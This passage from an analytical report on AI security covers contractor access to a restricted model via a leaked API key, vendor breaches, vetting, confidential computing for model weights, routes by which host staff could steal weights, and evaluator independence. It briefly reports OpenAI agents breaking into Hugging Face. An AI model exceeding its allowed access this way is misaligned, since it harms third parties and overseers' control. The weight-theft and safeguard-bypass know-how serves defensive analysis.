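The Risk Report also describes contractors who abused their position. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, the credential with which a program calls a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. The unauthorized access was possible for several weeks,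 including about two in which Mythos Preview was available with no biological classifiers set to block misuse.

Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day, but the contractors had already had access for weeks, and Anthropic's own monitoring had not detected them. Under least privilege, a key from a labelling platform would have given its holder access only to the models they were supposed to be labelling. Anthropic reviewed the logs and rated the biological risk as low. thezvi agrees, but worries far more about distillation, in which someone trains another model on a stronger model's output.

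Bloomberg had reported something similar in April, when it wrote that a small group in a private chat on Discord, a messaging service, had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) and *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describe the claims of Bloomberg's sources and Anthropic's reply.

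| | Anthropic in April | Bloomberg's sources in April | Anthropic in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Unnamed users of an unnamed vendor's environment | A handful of people, one of whom worked for a contractor | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | Under investigation | The contractor's access, and a guess at the model's location that drew on data from a breach at Mercor | A flaw that exposed an API key |
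| How long | Not stated | From announcement day, and still continuing | About two weeks for Mythos Preview |
| Extent | No evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment | Regular use, but no cyberattacks | No access to weights, customer data or core networks |

In April, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that it had access. The members' claim that they did nothing harmful calls for more caution, since they have an obvious reason to make it.

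The Discord case and the API-key case may well be the same incident. Both involved the same model, in the same month, with access through a vendor, and the tip could have been a reporter's enquiry. But the Discord group had one contractor in it, while the API-key case involved "a few contractors", and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects the two cases when describing the Risk Report. The safest count is one confirmed incident, with an unconfirmed account of how it may have happened.

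David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because Anthropic had shared the model with about 40 companies, where thousands of people probably had access. He's right that the number of people with access matters, but the reported leak came through a vendor's environment, so a shorter list of customers would not have prevented it.

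### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists who give feedback on AI models. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 April that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Lapsus$ practises extortion, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the amount.

The break-in at Mercor began with one of its own suppliers. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, Lapsus$ got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used and that a separate group, TeamPCP, had compromised. LiteLLM had reportedly relied on misleading compliance certificates from another company, Delve. Tom's Hardware treats the link from Mercor to Mythos Preview as established, although the evidence for it comes from Bloomberg's sources.

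If those sources are right, a compromise of LiteLLM, a piece of open-source software, helped to expose records held by the labelling firm Mercor, and those records helped strangers to find a restricted model. Vetting Mercor's staff would not have prevented any of these steps. Contract clauses that bind subcontractors might not have covered LiteLLM either, because open-source licences normally disclaim responsibility for faults. It would have helped if Mercor had held less information. The principle of least privilege applies to information as well as accounts, and someone who grades answers doesn't need to know how a developer names or arranges its systems.

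Mercor faced several class actions from people whose personal information had leaked, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. Meta's pause shows that a customer can punish a labelling vendor without waiting for a court. The developers that used Irregular were less able to do this because few other firms could replace it.

### Snowden and USIS

The US government has long entrusted secrets to contractors, but it decides for itself which of their staff are fit to have access to classified information. It had approved Edward Snowden. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents he had copied from the National Security Agency (NSA), where he worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He had been with the firm for less than three months, but had held a top-secret clearance for years, first at the Central Intelligence Agency and later at another contractor, Dell. He told the *South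 China Morning Post* that he had taken the Booz Allen job to collect more evidence.

Booz Allen also screened Snowden. Reuters reported that month that the firm's screeners had noticed possible discrepancies in what he said about his education, and that it hired him anyway. An employer may worry less about such discrepancies when the government has already cleared the candidate. The government, in turn, was relying on Booz Allen to supervise him day to day.

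A better background check might not have stopped Snowden, because he acted from conviction and had no criminal past. Tighter limits on his access would have been more useful. He had worked as a systems administrator, a job that gives people access to many files they don't need to read. The NSA responded by requiring two people for certain sensitive actions and announcing that it would cut its roughly 1,000 systems administrators by 90 per cent. Booz Allen fired Snowden and remained a major intelligence contractor. In 2016, the FBI arrested another of its employees, Harold Martin, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades while working for a series of contractors.

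The government had also outsourced much of the vetting. USIS, a private company, carried out Snowden's background reinvestigation in 2011. In January 2014, the US Justice Department filed a complaint in a lawsuit that Blake Percival, a former USIS manager, had started. The complaint alleged that between 2008 and 2012, to increase revenue and profit, USIS submitted at least 665,000 background investigations, about 40 per cent of its total, without the quality review its contract required. In the first three of those years, the government paid the company $11.7 million in performance bonuses.

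USIS's parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that it said the government owed it, and no court ruled on the allegations. The Office of Personnel Management, which bought the checks, had accepted USIS's word that each file was complete. If the allegations were true, the agency had asked for the right work and been falsely assured that it was done. Percival, who says USIS fired him for refusing to release unreviewed files, supplied the evidence the agency had lacked.

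### Who should vet, and what it costs

A vendor can vet quickly and knows the local language and records, but it earns money by filling positions. The developer knows what access each person will have, if its access settings are correct, and it suffers directly if a secret leaks. It has less reason to worry about harm to third parties, and it may struggle to check candidates in dozens of countries. A state can consult police and intelligence records that private firms can't, and can prosecute people who lie to it. The USIS case shows that these advantages depend on someone checking the vetting work.

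State vetting is also slow. In 2018, the US backlog reached about 725,000 investigations, and many top-secret clearances took more than a year. A labelling project may last only weeks, and evaluators have sometimes had less than a week to test a model before its release. Clearance might suit a small standing team that tests models for weapons knowledge, but it can't work for a labelling workforce that changes with every project.

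The checks are also intrusive. Applicants for US clearances answer questions about debts, drug use, mental health and foreign contacts, and their answers become a target for theft. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. The data stolen from Mercor also included its recruits' profiles and personal information. A developer that demanded a full background file on each of 50,000 contractors would create another such collection, probably held by the vendors whose security it doubts.

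Vetting can also exclude capable and harmless people. US clearances normally require citizenship, which would rule out many foreign-born AI researchers and many of the people best able to test a model in Hindi or Arabic. Even a fair check makes mistakes. Suppose that five of 50,000 contractors intend harm, and that a check catches four of them while wrongly rejecting 2 per cent of everyone else. It would turn away about 1,000 innocent people to stop those four. Migrants and refugees would probably be overrepresented among those wrongly rejected, because they tend to have foreign ties and incomplete records.

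Least privilege makes this trade-off much less painful. If only 1,000 of the 50,000 need an unfiltered model, the same error rate turns away about 20 innocent people. The developer can then vet the 1,000 itself, watch their sessions and end their access when the project ends. Everyone else can have a lighter check and a filtered model. The developer still has to check that the filters are on, which it can do by regularly sending a forbidden question from an ordinary labelling account. A test like that in May 2025 would probably have exposed Anthropic's gap within days.

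## Cloud providers as custodians of model weights

Least privilege is hard to apply to a cloud provider. A developer can restrict a labeller's account, but the provider has to enter the building, replace broken parts and update the software that its customers' programs run on. Anyone with that access may also be able to copy the weights of any model running on the machines.

### What a host controls

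The cloud provider decides who enters the data centre. It buys the servers and installs their firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine. It also runs the hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into separate virtual machines for different customers. Most providers offer a key management service, which holds encryption keys and controls which requests may use them. When something breaks, the provider's support staff may need access to any of these layers.

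Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under what they call the shared-responsibility model. The customer controls the software inside its virtual machines, the accounts that can reach them and the rules for using its keys. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer for security "in" it.

Suppose Halden, the developer from the earlier example, serves a model on virtual machines that it rents from a host called Corvane. Halden encrypts the weights and keeps the key in Corvane's key management service.

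| Layer | Who controls it | Evidence Halden can obtain | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Corvane | An assessor's attestation report; perhaps an escorted visit | Corvane |
| Servers and firmware | Corvane, using other firms' chips | A measurement of the firmware, signed by the chip | Corvane for tampering or a missed update; the chip maker for a design flaw |
| Hypervisor | Corvane | Corvane's service terms; an outside firm's review of the design | Corvane |
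| Keys | Halden writes the rules; Corvane runs the service | Corvane's log of each use of the key | Halden for a loose rule; Corvane if its staff get round a sound one |
| Virtual machine and accounts | Halden | Its own logs and tests | Halden |
| Support staff | Corvane and its subcontractors | Corvane's records of support sessions | Corvane; also Halden, if it approved a session it should have refused |

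In most of the rows where Corvane would answer for a failure, Corvane also supplies or arranges the evidence. Some of that evidence can still be good. Amazon designed its Nitro system so that its own operators have no way into a customer's virtual machine. It put this promise in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group reviewed the claim. But the signed measurement is the only item in Corvane's rows that Halden can check for itself without relying on Corvane's honesty about its software. (Engineers call this an attestation too, although it has nothing to do with an assessor's attestation report.)

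### How confidential computing works

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) distinguishes three states in which data need protection. Encryption at rest protects stored data, so a thief who steals a disk gets only scrambled numbers. Encryption in transit does the same for data crossing a network. Neither helps once the model is running, because the processor has to multiply the real weights. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) considers them too immature for models of this size. (Pattern Labs is the former name of Irregular, the evaluator with the open internet connection.)

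Confidential computing protects data while it is being processed. The machine runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, whose memory the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Halden would then release the weights only to a machine that can prove it is running the right program in such an environment. In the design Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, this takes six steps.

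1. Halden and Corvane agree on a small loader program, which decrypts the weights and runs the model. Each builds it from the same source code and checks that the resulting files are identical. They then compute the file's hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single instruction.
2. Halden encrypts the weights and puts them in Corvane's storage. It tells the key service to release the key only to a program with the agreed hash.
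3. Corvane starts the loader in the trusted environment. The hardware measures what is starting, by computing hashes of the boot software, the operating system and the loader.
4. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the environment, can decrypt it. The hardware puts the measurements and the public key into a document and signs it.
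5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with Halden's rule. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Corvane's ordinary software carries this message but can't read it.
6. The loader recovers the key, decrypts the weights and starts the model.

If a Corvane technician adds a line to the loader that copies the weights to a disk, the hash changes at step 3 and the key service withholds the key at step 5, so the technician has only an encrypted file.

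A large model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate from the main processor and often work in groups. The 2025 design covers a single GPU but not the connections between GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that encrypts those connections as well as the link from the main processor to the GPU. The main processor and the GPU each produce a signed report, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both reports pass verification.

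### What the developer still has to trust

Halden's deployment has a weakness at step 5, because Corvane runs the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a host's own key service the most convenient choice, but warn that the host could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. An intruder who took over Halden's administrator account could also decrypt them, by editing the rule. Confidential computing here protects Halden against a rogue technician at Corvane much better than against Corvane itself.

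Halden could run the key service on its own machines, but it would be difficult to build the service securely and check signed measurements correctly, and a mistake could do as much damage as a dishonest host. Halden could also put the key service inside the trusted environment, so that the key never leaves it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, requires this at the top two of its five security levels, which are meant to resist state-sponsored attackers.

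A matching measurement shows that nobody has changed the program, but it doesn't show that the program is safe. If someone finds a flaw in an old loader, the loader's hash remains valid until Halden removes it from the rule. Until then, an attacker can start the old loader, pass the check, obtain the key and exploit the flaw.

Physical access is the hardest problem. In TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Where the data took only a few values, they could match each encrypted value to the original. Intel (2025) replied that its product is still not meant to stop attacks of this type. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the equipment for such attacks costs less than $1,000. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key this way can forge a valid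 measurement for a machine anywhere.

Rezabek and colleagues propose a second signature, from a security chip the cloud provider has registered as part of its data centre. A customer could then confirm that the program is running in a Corvane data centre. The design assumes that Corvane won't attack its own machines, because its reputation is worth more than anything it could steal. That assumption is reasonable for bank or hospital records but more doubtful for frontier weights, since the host may be training a competing model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) likewise concludes that customers must still trust cloud providers to secure the hardware physically.

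Confidential computing is still worth having. Without it, an administrator at Corvane might copy the weights remotely, and the only trace would be in logs that Corvane keeps. If Corvane used it and had no access to the decryption key, a thief would probably need to exploit a flaw in the system or spend time alone with an opened server. NVIDIA now publishes a design for running frontier models on machines controlled by a developer's customers. This would create many more custodians, few of which would have as much reputation to lose as Amazon.

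### Hosts that invest in developers

By the end of 2024, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, whose models it hosts. Google also hosts them, and owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic according to court filings that the *New York Times* reported in March 2025. Google develops Gemini, so it is Anthropic's host, shareholder and competitor. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. The next month, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft.

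A host that owns shares in a developer has some reason to protect it, but not much. Suppose the host owns 14 per cent of the developer and could use stolen weights to move $1 billion of value from the developer to its own AI business. The host would gain $1 billion and lose $140 million on its shares.

Outright theft is also the least likely form of the conflict. A host can see how many chips a rival rents and when, which may reveal a large training run months before the rival announces a model. It also decides who gets scarce chips first, and it may have a right to technical information. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that the partnerships they had studied could give cloud providers sensitive technical and business information unavailable to others. Microsoft has little reason to steal OpenAI's models because it has a licence to them until 2032. Its conflict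 of interest is greater with Anthropic, since it also profits when OpenAI does well.

A host's stake in a developer may do the most damage after a breach. If one of the host's employees copies the weights and the news gets out, the host loses customers and its shares in the developer lose value. The developer has its own reasons to stay silent, as Irregular's customers did, so the two firms best placed to know about the theft would both benefit from hiding it.

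Using several hosts makes a developer less dependent on any one of them, but it also creates more copies of the weights. If each host has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing the weights, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of three hosts loses them is about 3 per cent per year. A developer with one host faces less of this risk but can't credibly threaten to leave.

### Whether a host's staff count as insiders

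In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists attacks on cloud infrastructure providers among the ways a thief might reach the weights. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including audit logs, penetration tests, protection against insiders and approval before anyone gains access to a deployed model. The report doesn't explain how Anthropic checks that partners have these controls.

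Two of Anthropic's controls show why the host's cooperation matters. One requires an employee who wants access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The other limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it would take a little over two days at ten megabytes per second, or about 23 days at one megabyte per second, which should give somebody time to notice. But a technician who opens a server can bypass Anthropic's approval system and carry the data out of the building without using the network.

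Anthropic says its ASL-3 standard protects against corporate espionage teams and most criminals, but it excludes "sophisticated insiders" from that claim. Its policy defines these as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

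The policy did not say whether an insider had to work for Anthropic. That November, Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that "insider" could not sensibly include employees of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He inferred from the regions where these companies sold Claude that its weights were in many of their ordinary data centres. He wrote that if a senior executive ordered a theft, staff could alter the access logs, or direct a new virtual machine to a computer they had prepared, and then copy its memory. He concluded that Anthropic was breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage.

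Two Anthropic employees gave different replies. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky wrote that the change in May had put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. Both can be true, because a host can have every required control even if those controls couldn't stop its own executives. Clinton's reply therefore leaves Habryka's main question open.

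Karnofsky later wrote that he had understood sophisticated insiders to mean people with authorised access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to "systems" instead. This reading weakens his first reply, because a technician who can open a server but isn't authorised to see the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, and the promise about corporate espionage would seem to apply to that technician again. Karnofsky also guessed that such a technician would find it quite hard to get the weights out, which may be right but is a separate argument. Habryka estimated that the policy's wording excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, while the readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access.

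They also disagreed about motive. Habryka estimated a roughly 6 per cent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would think such a theft worth the risk within a year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that it would be a felony, and that the damage to Microsoft from getting caught would far exceed any gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30 per cent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, that stolen weights make Microsoft 10 percentage points more likely to have it, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain would then be 3 per cent of the company's value, so the theft would pay unless getting caught cost more than 30 per cent of that value.

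The calculation leaves out prison, which an executive can't pass on to shareholders, and this makes Hodak's view more plausible. By the same calculation, if better evidence let Anthropic raise the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent, the theft would no longer be profitable once getting caught cost more than 6 per cent of the company's value. A foreign intelligence service that recruits a host's employee is probably a more serious threat than a host's chief executive, and the ASL-3 standard openly excludes that threat too.

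Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording, although he didn't show that anyone could actually steal the weights. Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, but Anthropic soon replaced the whole framework. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead published risk reports and a roadmap of goals that it may revise.

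In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) added data-centre physical security and platform security to that roadmap, because it is building its own data centres and making more use of bare-metal machines, which normally run without a host's hypervisor. Its broader programme of security improvements has a target date of 1 July 2027. In the example of Halden and Corvane, a similar shift to the developer's own data centres and bare-metal machines would move several rows of the table from the host to the developer. This would reduce the conflict of interest with a host, but fewer outsiders could notice a failure.

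Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It could reveal that someone had swapped or altered the model, but not that they had copied it. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October, it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although its trials had mostly measured lost productivity and had not focused on physical security. The published roadmap omits sensitive details, which Anthropic shares with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

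### The bank that paid for a breach in the cloud

The 2019 breach at Capital One, an American bank that kept its data on Amazon's cloud, shows who is held accountable when a failure involves both the host and the customer. That March, Paige Thompson, a former Amazon employee, found that the bank had misconfigured a firewall. She sent the firewall a request that made it fetch temporary credentials from an internal Amazon service and return them to her. The firewall's account had far more read access than it needed, so she could copy data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

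Capital One had encrypted data at rest, but this didn't prevent the theft because the system decrypted the data for anyone with the right credentials. The bank learned of the theft almost four months later, when a stranger reported it by email.

In August 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Amazon paid no fine and maintained that its systems had worked as designed. Under the shared-responsibility model it was right, because the bank was responsible for the firewall and its permissions.

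But Amazon had designed the service that gave out the credentials. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the company, arguing that it had long known of this type of attack and that Google and Microsoft already defended against it. In November 2019, Amazon introduced a version of the service that makes such attacks much harder, though customers had to choose to require it. A host can therefore meet its own security responsibilities while its defaults make a customer's mistake far more damaging. If Halden misconfigured a server with permission to read the weights and use their key, Halden would be held responsible for the theft, even if a safer default at Corvane would have prevented it.

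### How finance supervises its hosts

Financial regulators have dealt with this problem for longer than AI developers have, because thousands of banks depend on the same few suppliers. In the United States, the Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets federal banking agencies examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them itself. The bank must also notify its regulator of the contract.

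Regulators have used this power on a cloud provider. In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon site in Virginia. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon staff accompanied them and let them read certain documents on Amazon's laptops, but didn't let them take anything away. The visit came soon after the Capital One theft, which nobody had yet discovered. Examining Amazon would probably not have revealed the theft, since the fault was in Capital One's settings.

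The European Union has gone further with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. It prescribes terms for banks' contracts with technology suppliers and puts the most important suppliers under direct oversight. In November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, published their first list of critical providers. The 19 providers on it include the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

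One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each provider. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, including some outside the EU if the provider and the foreign authorities agree. If a provider refuses to cooperate, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with a turnover of €100 billion a year, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million in total.

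The penalty enforces access and reporting but not good security. The authority can only recommend that a provider repair a weakness, and the provider may refuse if it explains why. National regulators can then, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. Such an order would also hurt the banks, so a provider that many banks depend on may doubt that regulators will ever issue one.

Britain passed a similar law in 2023, and its detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The Bank of England and the two main financial regulators can then set rules for these suppliers, demand information, censure them publicly and restrict their services to financial firms. Unlike the EU's authorities, they can also issue binding orders, but they cannot fine a critical supplier. A year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had designated no suppliers.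 In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Treasury to designate the major cloud and AI providers by the end of that year.

### Microsoft's stolen key and its foreign engineers

A host's own failure can be much harder to see than Capital One's. In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show that a user has already logged in. They used it to forge tokens and enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft should have retired it. It was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work for government accounts too.

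Customers could not have prevented this, because the host's key overrode their settings. The State Department discovered the intrusion only because it had paid for a more expensive service with detailed logs, which customers on the standard service didn't have. After the breach, Microsoft made more logs available at no extra charge.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft had suggested that the key leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. The Board kept asking about this, and in March 2024 Microsoft corrected the post to admit that it had found no crash dump containing the key. It still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

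The Board achieved this without power to compel evidence or impose fines. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the report identified. In Bovens's terms, the Board was a forum that could question and judge but left the consequences to others. But it depended on the goodwill of both the company and the government. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese hacking campaign.

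Six months later, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. The engineers could not log in themselves, so they sent instructions to "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts knew too little about the technology to recognise a harmful command, and some earned little more than the minimum wage.

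The arrangement formally satisfied a rule about who could handle sensitive data, because everyone with access was a cleared US citizen. But engineers in China decided what those people typed. ProPublica later reported that a security plan Microsoft had submitted to the department mentioned escorted access but not the engineers in China, so an official who relied on the plan would have had no reason to ask about them.

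Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the first article. In August the department sent the company a formal letter of concern and demanded an outside audit, and in December Congress banned access to the department's cloud systems from China and several other countries. These actions came after a journalist uncovered the practice, which had gone on for about a decade at one of the most security-conscious customers in the world. A developer that asks its host only whether support staff have clearance could miss the same problem.

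### Who could examine a host of frontier weights

The financial supervisors can inspect the companies that hold model weights, and possibly the buildings where the weights are stored. A European inspector who examines how Amazon controls entry to a data centre may well be checking controls that also protect Claude's weights. This benefit is incidental, because DORA covers the risk a provider poses to financial firms and Britain's law covers the stability of the financial system, and the theft of a model's weights might not disrupt any bank.

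The American law is tied even more closely to the bank. If a bank uses Claude through Amazon for a service the Act covers, an examiner could perhaps ask how Amazon hosts Claude. But when Amazon stores an unreleased model for Anthropic, it is not serving a bank, so the Act gives the examiner no clear basis to ask about that storage.

Europe has a broader cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, which treats large cloud providers as essential whoever their customers are. National authorities can inspect them, order security audits and impose fines, with a maximum of at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is the best existing legal basis for examining a company that hosts frontier model weights. An inspector could ask who can open the servers, where the keys are and whether support staff abroad can issue commands. But the inspector would need to know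 that the weights were there, and the directive sets no special standard for protecting them. It is also of limited use for data centres in the United States, where American developers keep many of their weights and cloud providers have no general cybersecurity supervisor.

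## Independence of evaluators from the developers that pay them

Most outside evaluators of frontier models depend on the developer, which invites them, decides what to show them, often pays them, and decides whether to invite them again. A European financial supervisor is in a stronger position because it can question Amazon even if Amazon dislikes its conclusions, and Amazon can't choose a more favorable supervisor. Evaluators who depend on a developer can still do honest work, but readers need to know how much the developer could influence the result.

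### Five kinds of independence

An evaluator can be independent in some parts of its work but not others. Suppose Halden, the developer from the earlier examples, wants Brook to evaluate a model.

Brook has independence of selection if someone other than Halden chooses Brook and its team. It has independence of payment if its income doesn't depend on pleasing Halden. It has independence of access if it decides which models, records and employees to examine, and independence of method if it decides which questions to ask and how to test the answers. It has independence of publication if it can publish unwelcome findings without Halden's permission.

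One kind of independence does little to make up for the lack of another. If an evaluator refuses a developer's money but reads only the transcripts the developer picks, it may report honestly on a misleading sample. If the developer pays the whole fee but can't stop publication, readers will at least see a report, though the evaluator may soften it to win the next contract. Even the AI Security Institute, which is publicly funded, needs a developer's consent to test a model before release.

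### From informal pilots to written terms

METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude while it was still part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Some people later described this work as auditing. METR rejected that description in a statement on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and called the tests informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect a release. OpenAI gave the testers several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and didn't let them fine-tune any. The developers also provided free computing credits.

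OpenAI made more of its terms public in November 2025, when it published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. Assessors still sign non-disclosure agreements and need OpenAI's written approval to publish. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Some confidentiality review is reasonable, but the accuracy review is riskier. If an assessor writes that OpenAI's evidence is inadequate, OpenAI might treat this as a factual error and refuse approval. The excerpts also make the contract's own terms confidential, so an assessor needs permission to tell readers what conditions it accepted.

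OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the results. This rule prevents OpenAI from withholding a fee over a bad result, but an assessor may still worry that a bad result will keep it from being hired again.

Developers also differ in how much freedom they give outsiders to choose their methods. In confirmatory assessments, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, outsiders check the developer's own tests and reasoning. Reviewing a test's design might reveal that a test of biological-weapons ability mostly measures textbook microbiology, but it won't catch a mistake made while running the test. Other outsiders bring their own tests, but according to the Forum, developers still choose the time and depth of the assessment, which can limit what the assessor can do.

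METR's standard policy is to take no payment from developers for independent assessments, though it accepts free credits. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. According to a summary by METR (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement tells readers whether the redactions matter without revealing what was redacted. In March, METR (2026) similarly read an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models and judged the redactions against four criteria.

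### Two METR reports from inside the companies

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. METR worked on that investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

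| | Anthropic's Risk Report | OpenAI's Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Who arranged it | Anthropic and METR; work began on 6 March 2026 | OpenAI and METR, in an agreement of 29 July 2026 |
| Payment | Not stated in the review | No fee; about $400,000 in credits |
| What the developer opened | An internal review of the report, some monitoring results, the questions in a staff survey, and answers to METR's questions | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, 1.2 million message-board entries, and nine researchers |
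| What it withheld from METR | Full records of its follow-up conversations with survey respondents | Use of the main model involved, and direct access to data on its infrastructure |
| Control over the text | Could redact sensitive details or veto publication; did neither | Could redact any non-public information except the basic scope and terms, and redacted some; also commented on the draft |

To assess Opus 4.6's research ability, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had become too good for most of its automated tests. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR found that the lowest answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as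 one who put it at 0.1 per cent.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the eleven whose answers implied less risk, and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which nobody could have discovered from the published report.

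METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion, partly because of METR's own tests and partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR could reject the evidence and still accept the conclusion because it had other evidence that Anthropic didn't control.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result after seeing the criticism, so it published reviews of both the original report and the expected revision. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. If METR had reviewed only the corrected text, readers would not have learned about the mistake.

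Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's review, but the veto could still have affected what METR wrote. Vetoes can also distort the public record by keeping critical reviews out of it. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them critical, and developers block two of the critical ones. Readers then see one critical review out of eight instead of three out of ten. Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes.

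METR's investigation at OpenAI began with two days at the company's offices and grew to six days over three visits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had proposed for any investigation of this kind. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were adequate. The Decoder had reported that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. In this one, METR could investigate the agents' reasoning in detail but could not trace the root cause into their training.

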